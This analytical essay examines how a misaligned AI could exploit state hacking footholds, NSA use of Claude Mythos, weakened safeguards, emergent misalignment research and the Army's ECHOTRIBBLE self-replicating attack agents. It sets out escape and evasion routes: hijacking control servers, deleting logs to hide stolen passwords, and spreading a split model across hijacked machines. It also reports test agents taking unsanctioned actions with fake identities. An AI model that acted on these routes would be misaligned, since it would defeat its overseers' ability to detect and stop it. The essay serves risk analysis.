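In 2012 someone changed Q, a constant used by the Dual EC random number generator, in Juniper's ScreenOS code. The new value stayed there for more than three years, and anyone who knew the matching secret number, d, could read customers' encrypted traffic just by recording it. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this by substituting their own Q and decrypting a connection. ScreenOS should have disguised Dual EC's output with a second generator, but a programming error caused it to skip that step.

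Documents leaked in 2013 led many cryptographers to believe that the NSA had designed Dual EC to be breakable, but nobody has proved that the original Q was a back door. Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing people involved in Juniper's investigation, that hackers linked to the Chinese government had changed Q. Whoever changed it still had to break into Juniper and alter its source code. But the existing design let them replace one long number with another, a change that looks harmless, instead of writing and hiding a back door of their own.

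Turla, a hacking group widely linked to Russia, took over other hackers' access more directly. In October 2019 the British centre and the NSA reported in *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims* that Turla had acquired Iranian hacking tools and tested them on networks it had already broken into on its own. It then scanned computers in at least 35 countries for a back door that the Iranians had left, and used the ones it found. It also broke into the Iranians' control servers, used them to make infected machines download Turla's software, and stole lists of victims, passwords and the tools' code. The two agencies judged that the Iranians almost certainly did not know Turla was using their tools and access.

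A third precedent concerns access that a government required by law. Since 1994, American telephone companies have had to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. Salt Typhoon, another group that the US government links to China, broke into several of these companies. *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841*, by the security vendor Silent Push, says that the group reached systems for court-authorised wiretaps and data on more than a million mobile phone users. The FBI and CISA confirmed in a joint statement in November 2024 that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests. The statement does not mention the hackers ordering wiretaps themselves.

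In each case the second party found a working mechanism in place: a number in the firewall's code, a back door that accepted commands or a wiretap system. Volt Typhoon leaves fewer such mechanisms, because its access consists largely of passwords. The people who exploited these mechanisms also probably worked for state intelligence services, with years to spend and no need to hide from their employers.

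### Three ways to a foothold

A misaligned system could copy Turla and take over the operator's control servers. It would first have to find them, and Volt Typhoon puts as many as six hijacked devices between itself and a victim. Lumen's researchers had an unusual advantage in tracing this pattern because their company carries a large share of internet traffic. Even so, *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes the lead researcher as saying that it often felt like "a wild goose chase". An AI system that monitored traffic for a telephone company might see the same pattern. It would then have to break into the computers of professional hackers, steal the passwords and use them before anyone changed them. If it succeeded, it could gain access to many networks at once.

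Finding the same weakness is much easier, and the system could do it without knowing that Volt Typhoon exists. It would need a list of exposed devices, which commercial search engines provide, and either a published exploit or the skill to write one. Many owners take a long time to fix known flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites figures from the telecommunications company Verizon showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to do so was 43 days. A system that enters this way has to repeat the earlier intruder's months of quiet exploration.

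The system could instead be the operator's own agent. It would not need to break in, because the operator would have given it the passwords, the diagrams and the relay network. But the operator would have to be willing to let an AI model work inside victims' networks, and the system would have to hide its real aims. Some operators may already be willing. *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, relays a Google report that a China-linked group ran AI tools inside networks it had entered, using the victims' passwords and computing power. The column is a weak source, and nothing in it suggests that the tools had goals of their own.

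Secrecy would make such an agent difficult to supervise. Volt Typhoon's operators delete logs and avoid unnecessary traffic in and out of a victim's network. An agent that did the same would leave its employers few records to check its work against. If it copied passwords for its own later use, the missing log entries would look like part of its usual effort to avoid detection.

### Eviction and isolation

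Replacing a firewall or closing an account removes one foothold, but investigators who learn what to look for from one foothold can find many more. The 2024 advisory told infrastructure operators how to search for Volt Typhoon. It also advised them to replace equipment that manufacturers no longer support and to require multifactor authentication.

The exposure also changed what governments ask of operators. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, which The Washington Times (2026) describes as partly a response to Volt Typhoon. In a page quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and intruders will have some access to their OT. It asks them to plan to disconnect vital systems and run them alone "for weeks to months". CI Fortify follows earlier guidance from ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's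 cyber security centre, which had set a goal of three months.

Joint guidance published in July 2026 by ASD's ACSC (2026) and its partners, including CISA, explains how to disconnect vital systems in stages. In its example, a power transmission company first stops remote workers from reaching the control network, then staff on site who connect from other systems. It then cuts the links to its office network and to other control networks, until the vital systems stand alone. The guidance recommends physical separation, with no shared switches or servers, over separation by software settings, which it calls "minimally effective". The same separation would help keep out a misaligned AI system.

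Isolation also has drawbacks. Disconnected systems miss patches, outsiders can no longer help monitor them, and staff have to carry data in on removable drives that may be infected. Disconnection does not remove malware already inside a system, so operators also have to be able to rebuild their systems.

Progress is uneven. In September 2026 CISA was still assessing whether organisations could isolate and recover, and its recovery guidance was not ready, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. CISA also ended six kinds of free security assessment that month, partly because of its workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two test intrusions at organisations that had asked for them. One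 organisation noticed nothing while CISA's team took over workstations and spread through the network, but the other caught the first attempt.

### The four questions for hidden access

Volt Typhoon must keep returning to the networks it has compromised to collect new passwords, or it loses access. A misaligned AI system that stole a list of those networks would have to do the same, and each visit would give defenders another chance to detect the intrusion.

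A misaligned AI could get a state hacking group's hidden access by breaking into the group's control servers or by working as the group's own agent. Breaking in is hard if the group is careful, and Turla's success against the Iranians shows only that some groups are careless. The group's own agent would have the access from its first day, whatever precautions the victim takes. The risk therefore depends heavily on how far hacking groups trust AI agents with their work.

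An attacker inside an office network still has much to do before controlling a power station. Each plant has its own equipment, and the attacker has to learn what a command will do before sending it. The National CIO Review (2026) relays a Dragos report on attackers who used Claude and GPT models against a water utility in Mexico but never reached its control systems. That is a single case in which people directed the attack, and developers have since built more capable models. A misaligned system would also have reason to be selective about what it damaged, because its own hardware needs electricity and network connections. It might gain more from the hidden access to telecommunications networks, which could help it watch its opponents or interrupt their response, than from a general blackout.

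Volt Typhoon's access would mainly save a misaligned AI system time. A capable system could break into many of the same networks itself, because their owners have left known flaws open. It would find it harder to shorten the months of watching how a plant works and who logs in when, because some of that information appears only as staff do their jobs. A system that had to act within days would therefore gain far more from Volt Typhoon's footholds and notes than one that could wait.

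## Claude Mythos at the NSA and other models supplied to states with fewer safeguards

A state's hackers can give an AI model their tools and hidden access by using it in their work. The best-documented possible case is Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find unknown software flaws and write exploits for them. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of those abilities, but the NSA, which built EternalBlue, soon had it.

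### What the NSA does with Mythos

In April, Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, the first version of the model. It was unclear how the agency was using it. About 40 organisations had access at the time, and the others mostly used it to look for flaws in their own systems.

In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the agency to adapt the model and support its use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The sources were again unnamed. One told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. But it remained unclear whether the NSA had used the model in a live campaign or whether the engineers had helped with one, according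 to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the report. Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA* reports that another source, close to Anthropic, argued that the United States needs offensive capabilities to strengthen its defences, since its adversaries could build similar tools.

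The same month, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two people familiar with the matter. One of them thought the agency might still have earlier versions. The administration has since lifted the restrictions.

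Also in June, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Mythos could still have broken into the systems during an authorised test, but nobody has published what access the testers started with, and breaking in from inside a network is much easier than from outside.

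The fullest account of the NSA's use of Mythos is a New York Times article from August, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials told the newspaper that the NSA was using Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". Looking for weaknesses in a foreign network is preparation for an attack, but none of these reports describes Mythos carrying one out.

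The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that the agency wanted access to all AI models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or borrowing one to test classified networks. The difference matters for safety because a developer can monitor and switch off its own service but may have no control over a copy on someone else's computers. In September, Defense One (2026) reported that NSA analysts would probably soon use AI to evaluate scattered information much faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks.

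### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

While the NSA was adopting Mythos, the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was removing Anthropic's other models from its systems. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, which prevents suppliers from forbidding anything the law allows.

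Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate how AI could be used to watch Americans. Hegseth replied that the missile maker Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Pirate Wires that he had found 25 pages of restrictions in the contracts he inherited, including a ban on using the model to plan strikes. At the end of February the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

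In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to supply AI for its secret and top-secret networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It was unclear whether all eight already had permission to operate on those networks. Michael said that relying on a single partner had been irresponsible.

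The NSA got different terms. In May, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract that omitted the phrase "any lawful use" and included a clause to keep the model away from Americans' data. White House officials thought intelligence agencies could easily accept this because the law already restricts their surveillance of Americans.

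Anthropic challenged the supply chain label under two statutes and has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly,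 according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

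### Four ways to reduce a model's safeguards

A developer can make several changes for a government customer, each without the others, but news reports often don't distinguish between them. It can loosen the usage terms, which changes the contract but not the model. It can train the model to refuse fewer requests. It can switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers, as developers also do when they test how well a model can attack. Or it can stop monitoring what the customer does.

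The California court order is the best public evidence, because both sides accepted the facts in it. By January 2026, the terms for Claude Gov permitted offensive cyber operations. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

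The evidence on refusals is less direct. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial version. This suggests Claude Gov refuses less, but the difference could come from either different training or the absence of a blocking classifier.

| Change | Claude Gov at the Pentagon | Mythos at the NSA | Models from the eight companies |
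|---|---|---|---|
| Looser usage terms | Documented, with two bans kept | Reported, but the contract is classified | Documented: lawful use |
| Less refusal training | Suggested by the refusals at the health agency | Not documented | Not documented |
| Blocking classifiers off | Documented: the monitor cannot intervene | Not documented | Not documented |
| Less monitoring by the developer | Documented | Not documented | Not documented |

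The gaps in the NSA column matter because Mythos is the most capable attacker in the table. The half-dozen engineers reportedly adapted the model for the agency, which could mean anything from retraining it to connecting it to the agency's software.

According to a press report, Google's agreement lets the government ask for changes to the safety settings of Google's models. If correct, this would fill part of the last column, but it is unconfirmed, and DefenseScoop's account of the Pentagon's announcement does not mention such a term. Even a confirmed right to ask would not show whether the Pentagon had asked or which settings, if any, Google had changed.

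### Why a model that refuses less is not thereby misaligned

Writing an exploit at an NSA employee's request is not misalignment, even if the result is dangerous, because the model has done what its operator intended. The appeals court's majority worried about the opposite case, in which Claude refuses work that the Pentagon believes it has contracted for. A model that refuses to write exploits for strangers could still have goals of its own.

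Reducing safeguards can also make a misaligned model harder to stop or detect. A classifier that blocks attack code does so whether a person asked for the code or the model decided to write it. A developer that reads records of unusual behaviour may notice a model doing things that nobody requested. If the developer removes these checks for a government customer, the customer has to replace them.

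A training experiment complicates the distinction between refusing less and having the wrong goals. In the Nature paper *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the trained model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

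The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. In some tests of other models, it reached 50%. Betley and colleagues call this spread from a narrow task to general behaviour "emergent misalignment".

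They also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the users' requests so that each user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The effect almost disappeared, so learning to write insecure code could not by itself have caused it. A likely explanation is that the original examples showed an assistant deceiving the user, and the model learned to behave like that sort of assistant more generally.

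Betley and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests. It accepted far more of them than the model trained on insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the general questions. The insecure-code model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a customer who checked only for refusals could have mistaken that model for the safer of the two.

The control with the security class is mildly reassuring about training models for attack. An NSA employee can ask openly for an exploit, and a model that supplies a working one deceives nobody in the conversation. A developer could write training examples in that form. But real operations also involve deceiving the people who run the target network, often over many steps, and the experiment did not test that. It mostly measured models' written answers to questions, which are weak evidence of what they would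 do with tools over weeks. No one has publicly shown that Anthropic trained the NSA's version of Mythos on attacks.

Testing may also miss the effect. In another variant, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase, and it gave misaligned answers only when that phrase was present. An agency that tested such a model without the phrase would not have seen the misaligned answers.

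### A capability inside a trusted network

If a model in a secret network had goals of its own, it would already be inside the perimeter, and its users would expect it to write exploits and study foreign networks. The California order lists as undisputed facts that models like Claude can depart from their trainers' goals and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. In the same case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings people cannot read from the outside. That concession helps Anthropic against its competitors, but it also means that the same uncertainty applies to the models that replaced Claude.

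The users of these models have security clearances. Vetting reduces the danger that someone will misuse a model, although Peter Williams was considered trustworthy when he sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker. But vetting users does not address any goals the model itself has. Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" the NSA's use of AI, but this concerned compliance with surveillance law. An analyst can confirm that a search was legal without noticing that the model left something out of its answer.

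Checking is harder when there are many agents. Staff deployed hundreds of thousands of them in five months on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for less sensitive work, according to DefenseScoop. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser who welcomed the May agreements, told DefenseScoop that users would need training against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines.

A stronger reply is that the intelligence agencies' classified networks are air-gapped and run in separate data centres, so a misaligned model there could not easily send out a copy of itself or contact other systems. But an agency cannot break into a foreign network without some connection to it. If staff carry each exploit across the gap and run it themselves, they control the dangerous step. If the agency lets a model operate directly on the foreign network, the isolation no longer contains it. It is not publicly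 known whether the NSA does either with Mythos.

Isolation also keeps the developer out. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. This lack of access reassures a military customer, but it also means that if Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in a delivered model, it would have to persuade the customer to switch it off. In June, by contrast, parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 within days of a decision made elsewhere, so someone outside the agency could withdraw access to at least that version.

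The defensive gains are real, though outsiders cannot measure them. Michael told reporters in May that the government had "hardened up networks" using AI such as Mythos (Business Today, 2026). Such repairs would also help keep out a misaligned AI, but the NSA provides no such protection when it finds a weakness in a Chinese or Iranian network and keeps it secret. Senior officials have defended the NSA's access to Mythos mainly by citing its value for American defences, but that is a stronger argument for a version that finds and repairs flaws than for one adapted for attack.

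### The four questions for a model inside a secure network

A copy of Mythos on an isolated network could keep running after Anthropic stops supporting it. Its knowledge of software would become outdated, but it would lose less of its usefulness than a stockpile of exploits would, because it can find new flaws. Laws and contracts may end its use sooner, as the export controls did for parts of the NSA.

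If the NSA's own model is misaligned, it is already running inside the agency. An outside AI system trying to steal the model would have to enter a classified network and copy out a very large file, which is probably harder than stealing an exploit or a list of passwords. The NSA's version may also be no easier to find than the copies held by Anthropic or its other customers.

Mythos clearly has the skill to use what it knows, but its permissions are unknown. A model that only answers analysts' questions could mislead them or insert a flaw into code they later run, but it would need their cooperation to do more. A model that could run commands on foreign networks would need much less cooperation. An agency might see the change from the first arrangement to the second as an ordinary gain in speed.

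A misaligned system outside the NSA would save little work by stealing a model like this if it could already carry out attacks equally well. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the best openly available models less than a year behind the leading ones, so the theft might save the system some months. A misaligned model already working for the NSA would gain knowledge of the agency's targets and tools, a legitimate reason to handle them, and users who expect secrecy, which it could not easily get on its own.

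## ECHOTRIBBLE, AI attack agents developed with little outside review

The NSA reportedly had a general-purpose model adapted for hacking, whereas the US Army is commissioning AI agents intended mainly for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) made the programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, widely known on 19 October 2026. It described documents that Army Cyber Command had circulated to possible contractors.

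### What the Army asked for

Army Cyber Command defends the Army's networks and hacks military targets, work that soldiers have mostly done themselves. Under ECHOTRIBBLE, it wants AI agents that navigate computer networks on their own and "neutralize" targets. In a question-and-answer document for vendors, the organisers say this could mean disabling a target temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. They also describe the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

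The command's technology centre runs the programme with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence non-profit in Augusta, Georgia. The non-profit's public project page lists some of the other requirements, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). The tool must move stealthily, take up little space, work on air-gapped networks and "operate with minimal human oversight". In one example from slides shown to vendors, the software starts from a single laptop, searches the laptop's network for more targets and builds a separate version of itself for each type of device it finds: a tablet, a desktop Mac and a Windows machine.

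The agents should also report to the Army as little as possible and hide any transmissions they have to make. When they finish, they should destroy themselves, ideally before the victim notices them. Operators can set triggers beforehand that determine what the agents attack and where.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, pieced together the timetable from public records. The organisers presented the idea on 24 June to 43 people from 29 organisations. A public notice followed on 16 July, and companies sent in 65 proposals. Five companies presented theirs to assessors between 6 and 8 October, and the assessors chose one, which the non-profit does not name. According to the slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. But the contract was still pending in late October, so the prototype may arrive much later.

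Nobody has publicly reported a working tool. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including one about how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage. The requirements therefore show what the Army wants, but the finished tool may not meet all of them. Some may also conflict, because the most capable AI models need data-centre hardware. A copy small enough for an iPad would either contain a much weaker model or have to connect to a larger one elsewhere, which would create the traffic the Army wants to avoid.

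### Why the requirements resemble warning signs

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists "self-proliferation" as a dangerous ability. This includes a model's ability to break out of the system it runs on and exploit gaps in the monitoring of its behaviour. Several of the Army's requirements come close to that description.

| Requirement | Use in an attack | Concern for a safety evaluator |
|---|---|---|
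| Minimal human oversight | The agent can work where no one can reach it | Nobody is there to correct it |
| Copying itself to other devices | It reaches more targets | Switching off one machine does not stop it |
| Few reports, hidden transmissions | The victim sees less traffic | Its operators see less too |
| Deleting itself | The victim has nothing to study | Investigators have nothing to study |

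They coincide because the agent's enemy and its developers would use the same methods to stop it. An enemy administrator who discovers the agent will try to disconnect it, remove every copy and find out what it did. Its developers would have to do the same if it began to pursue goals they had not intended. An agent that can stop the administrator from taking these steps has a good chance of stopping its developers too.

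Evaluators worry most about a model that copies itself unasked, because that is evidence about its goals as well as its abilities. If an ordinary office assistant copied itself to another machine and stopped reporting, its owner would know at once that something was wrong. The same behaviour from ECHOTRIBBLE would look like normal operation, so the Army would lose this evidence.

The Army has set very different requirements for Project Griffin, a separate programme for agents that defend its own network. It wants an automatic record of the agents' actions, a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*. A faulty defensive agent would mostly harm the Army itself, whereas an attack agent's first mistakes would probably harm someone else. There is also a technical obstacle to giving attack agents the same controls,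 because a signal-based kill switch cannot reach an agent on an air-gapped network. A built-in time limit would need no signal, but the Army has not said whether it wants one.

Self-deletion, if it worked, would itself be a safeguard, because it would leave fewer copies for anyone to capture. But it would have to work nearly every time. In a hypothetical operation with 500 copies, each with an independent 1% chance of failing to delete itself, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. With few reports coming back, the operators might not know how many copies had existed.

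### A catastrophe without superintelligence

Dubber and Lazar argued in 2025, before ECHOTRIBBLE, that autonomous military cyber agents could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. They complain that writers on AI safety describe loss of control vaguely, seldom explaining how a runaway system would do damage. Writers on military AI concentrate on armed robots. A rogue robot can do only limited harm because it soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, while software needs none of these and can copy itself.

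Dubber and Lazar see two reasons for states to build such agents. The first is coercion, because a government that can threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water has a strong bargaining position. Military agents are therefore likely to target infrastructure. The second is retaliation. An agent could serve as a "cyber dead hand" that strikes back automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders or cuts it off from the internet. That might appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect both motives to push states into fielding agents before testing them properly.

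ECHOTRIBBLE supports part of this, since a state has now asked for agents that act alone and replicate, and planned to have a prototype within months. But the example in the slides involves a laptop and an iPad, and nothing public connects the programme with power stations. A different project provides better evidence on infrastructure. World Journal's *五角大廈AI軍事用途曝 打造網攻工具找出中國電網弱點*, a Chinese-language article relaying Financial Times reporting, reports that the Pentagon was discussing automated reconnaissance of China's power grid and utilities with leading AI companies. The sources were unnamed, and the Pentagon did not comment. No public evidence shows that any state has built a cyber dead hand.

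Dubber and Lazar then argue that a single model in one data centre is easy to switch off, but once an agent has escaped and copied itself to networks in many countries, defenders have to find every copy. The agent could also divide a large model into pieces and run each on a different machine, with spare copies of each piece. If defenders removed some of the machines, the others would take over and put new copies elsewhere.

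The spare copies let the model keep running when some machines go offline. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent splits its model into 20 pieces on 20 hijacked machines, each online 90% of the time. All 20 pieces are online at once only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). With three copies of each piece, on 60 machines, the model can run about 98% of the time ((1 − 0.1³)²⁰). This assumes that machines go offline independently, which would stop being true if defenders found a trace common to the hijacked machines and cleaned them all at once.

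Such an agent would also run slowly. A language model generates text one word fragment at a time, and the calculation for each fragment would pass through all 20 pieces in turn. At 50 milliseconds a step, a plan of 1,000 fragments would take about 17 minutes. Dubber and Lazar accept that delays and limited bandwidth are real constraints, but regard them as engineering problems that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. The delay would hardly affect an agent that hides for months, but it would be a serious handicap once defenders began to remove it.

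### Three objections and the weakest step

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. One is that autonomous agents are too fragile, because language models fail in unfamiliar situations and an enemy can feed them misleading data. They reply that computer networks are easier to understand than a battlefield, because messages between machines follow published formats and carry labels. They also point out that WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world with no ability to adapt. The comparison partly supports their case, since Hutchins slowed WannaCry by registering a single web address, and an agent that could change its own plan might have got round that. But the two worms show only that spreading takes little intelligence. Surviving for months while people search for the agent takes much more, and fragility would matter more there.

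Another objection is that people would notice a large model being moved. Dubber and Lazar list several thefts in which hackers copied hundreds of gigabytes before anyone noticed. They add that an agent could install its full model only on machines with idle processors and leave tiny programs elsewhere. This is a good answer about moving a model but a less complete one about running it, because a running model keeps using electricity and processors that somebody pays for after the copying ends. An agent would need machines whose owners don't watch them closely for a long time.

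The last objection is that states could ban these agents, as they have limited nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar doubt it. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state can't let inspectors examine its exploits without making them useless. Code also spreads more easily than uranium, as the Shadow Brokers leaks showed. Dubber and Lazar also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent. These are arguments against a worldwide ban on all such agents, but a government could still restrict its own. The US Army, for example, could limit how many copies its agents make of themselves without a treaty or foreign inspectors.

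The argument is weakest in its final step, from an agent nobody can remove to a catastrophe. An agent that escaped while trying to disable one enemy's command network would have no obvious reason to attack the world's water supplies. For that, its builders would have to give it a much broader target, or it would have to develop a new goal of its own. Dubber and Lazar do not estimate how much harm an escaped agent would cause. They also set a lower threshold for catastrophe than Chin, whose threshold is several million deaths. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, near the bottom of their scale.

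A weaker version of the argument requires fewer assumptions. Even an escaped agent that did little damage would leave copies of itself on machines around the world. A different AI system with its own goals might then take over those copies, as Turla took over the Iranians' back doors.

### Legal exemptions and outside testing

The European Union's AI Act does not cover agents like these, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that also has civilian uses stays within the Act. The exclusion covers AI systems, not the models they are built on, so a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe should still have duties for the model itself, though not for the attack agent an army builds on it. The Act would not govern a US Army operation in any case, but the exclusion means that a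 European army building its own ECHOTRIBBLE would not have to submit it for assessment either.

American rules contain similar gaps. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use, but the January 2023 version exempts autonomous cyber capabilities. The White House's April 2025 rules require federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, but exempt national security systems. Military lawyers do review new weapons, including cyber weapons, but their task is to decide whether a weapon is lawful, not whether an AI model has goals its developers did not intend. Stricter classified rules may exist.

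Brigadier General Reid Novotny is the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, which directs military cyber operations across the armed services. In April he told the news site Axios that existing military rules cover the danger to civilian systems such as hospitals, and that the command checks that a model does what it should. "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool," he said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a tool that must work with minimal oversight, although "minimal" could still mean that a person launches the agent and sets its triggers. Novotny also wants operators to be able to switch between models, including Chinese ones. Each switch would require new tests, because a result for one model is weak evidence about the next.

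Some government testers could examine such agents. The Commerce Department's AI testing institute, for example, had access to Claude Mythos in April. But nothing public suggests that it has tested ECHOTRIBBLE or the agents Army Cyber Command already uses.

Outside researchers don't know which model ECHOTRIBBLE will use, what examples its developers will train it on or what behaviour they will reward. They probably wouldn't hear about an agent that ignored a trigger, or one that a soldier stopped just in time. Civilian testers have been more open. In August Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The institute explained that it had allowed internet access and that the models' classifiers were off, which lets others judge what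 the number means. One of those agents created fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human volunteer rejected the code.

Members of Congress may also lack information. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the top Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees asked the White House for a closed-door briefing on its use of AI chatbots and any incidents involving them. Their examples of misuse included a near miss in which the military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. The committees responsible for the armed forces may know more.

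There are strong reasons for secrecy in this case. Dubber and Lazar themselves warn that someone who obtained only an agent's model could rebuild the rest, and they favour limits on what researchers publish. Nobody should put a working attack agent online for independent review. But the Army could release the number of tests, the number of unexpected actions and a general description of each, as the British institute did, without helping anyone who stole an agent.

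### The people who check the agents' work

Separately from ECHOTRIBBLE, Army Cyber Command already uses AI agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people, in April 2026 to build and train them. The agents fill roles that people hold in the command, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents* (2026), some play the attacker in exercises, and 17 teams search the Pentagon's network for intruders every day. The task force has avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost, so outsiders can't judge the Army's agents from the safety tests that AI companies publish for those models.

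Eubank describes close supervision. An agent must qualify before it can take part in missions, TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs* reports. He told a conference in October that people check each agent's work daily and retrain it after mistakes, and that for now every task has a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes him as saying that none of the agents "have strayed to this point".

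These are real precautions, but Eubank did not give the numbers needed to judge how much they prove. An agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would still have about a 4% chance of thirty clean runs in a row (0.9³⁰). After 3,000 clean runs, a rate above one in a thousand would be unlikely. Both calculations assume that the supervisors notice every lapse. Retraining has the same limit, since people can correct only the mistakes they catch, and an agent might learn to avoid those and still make others.

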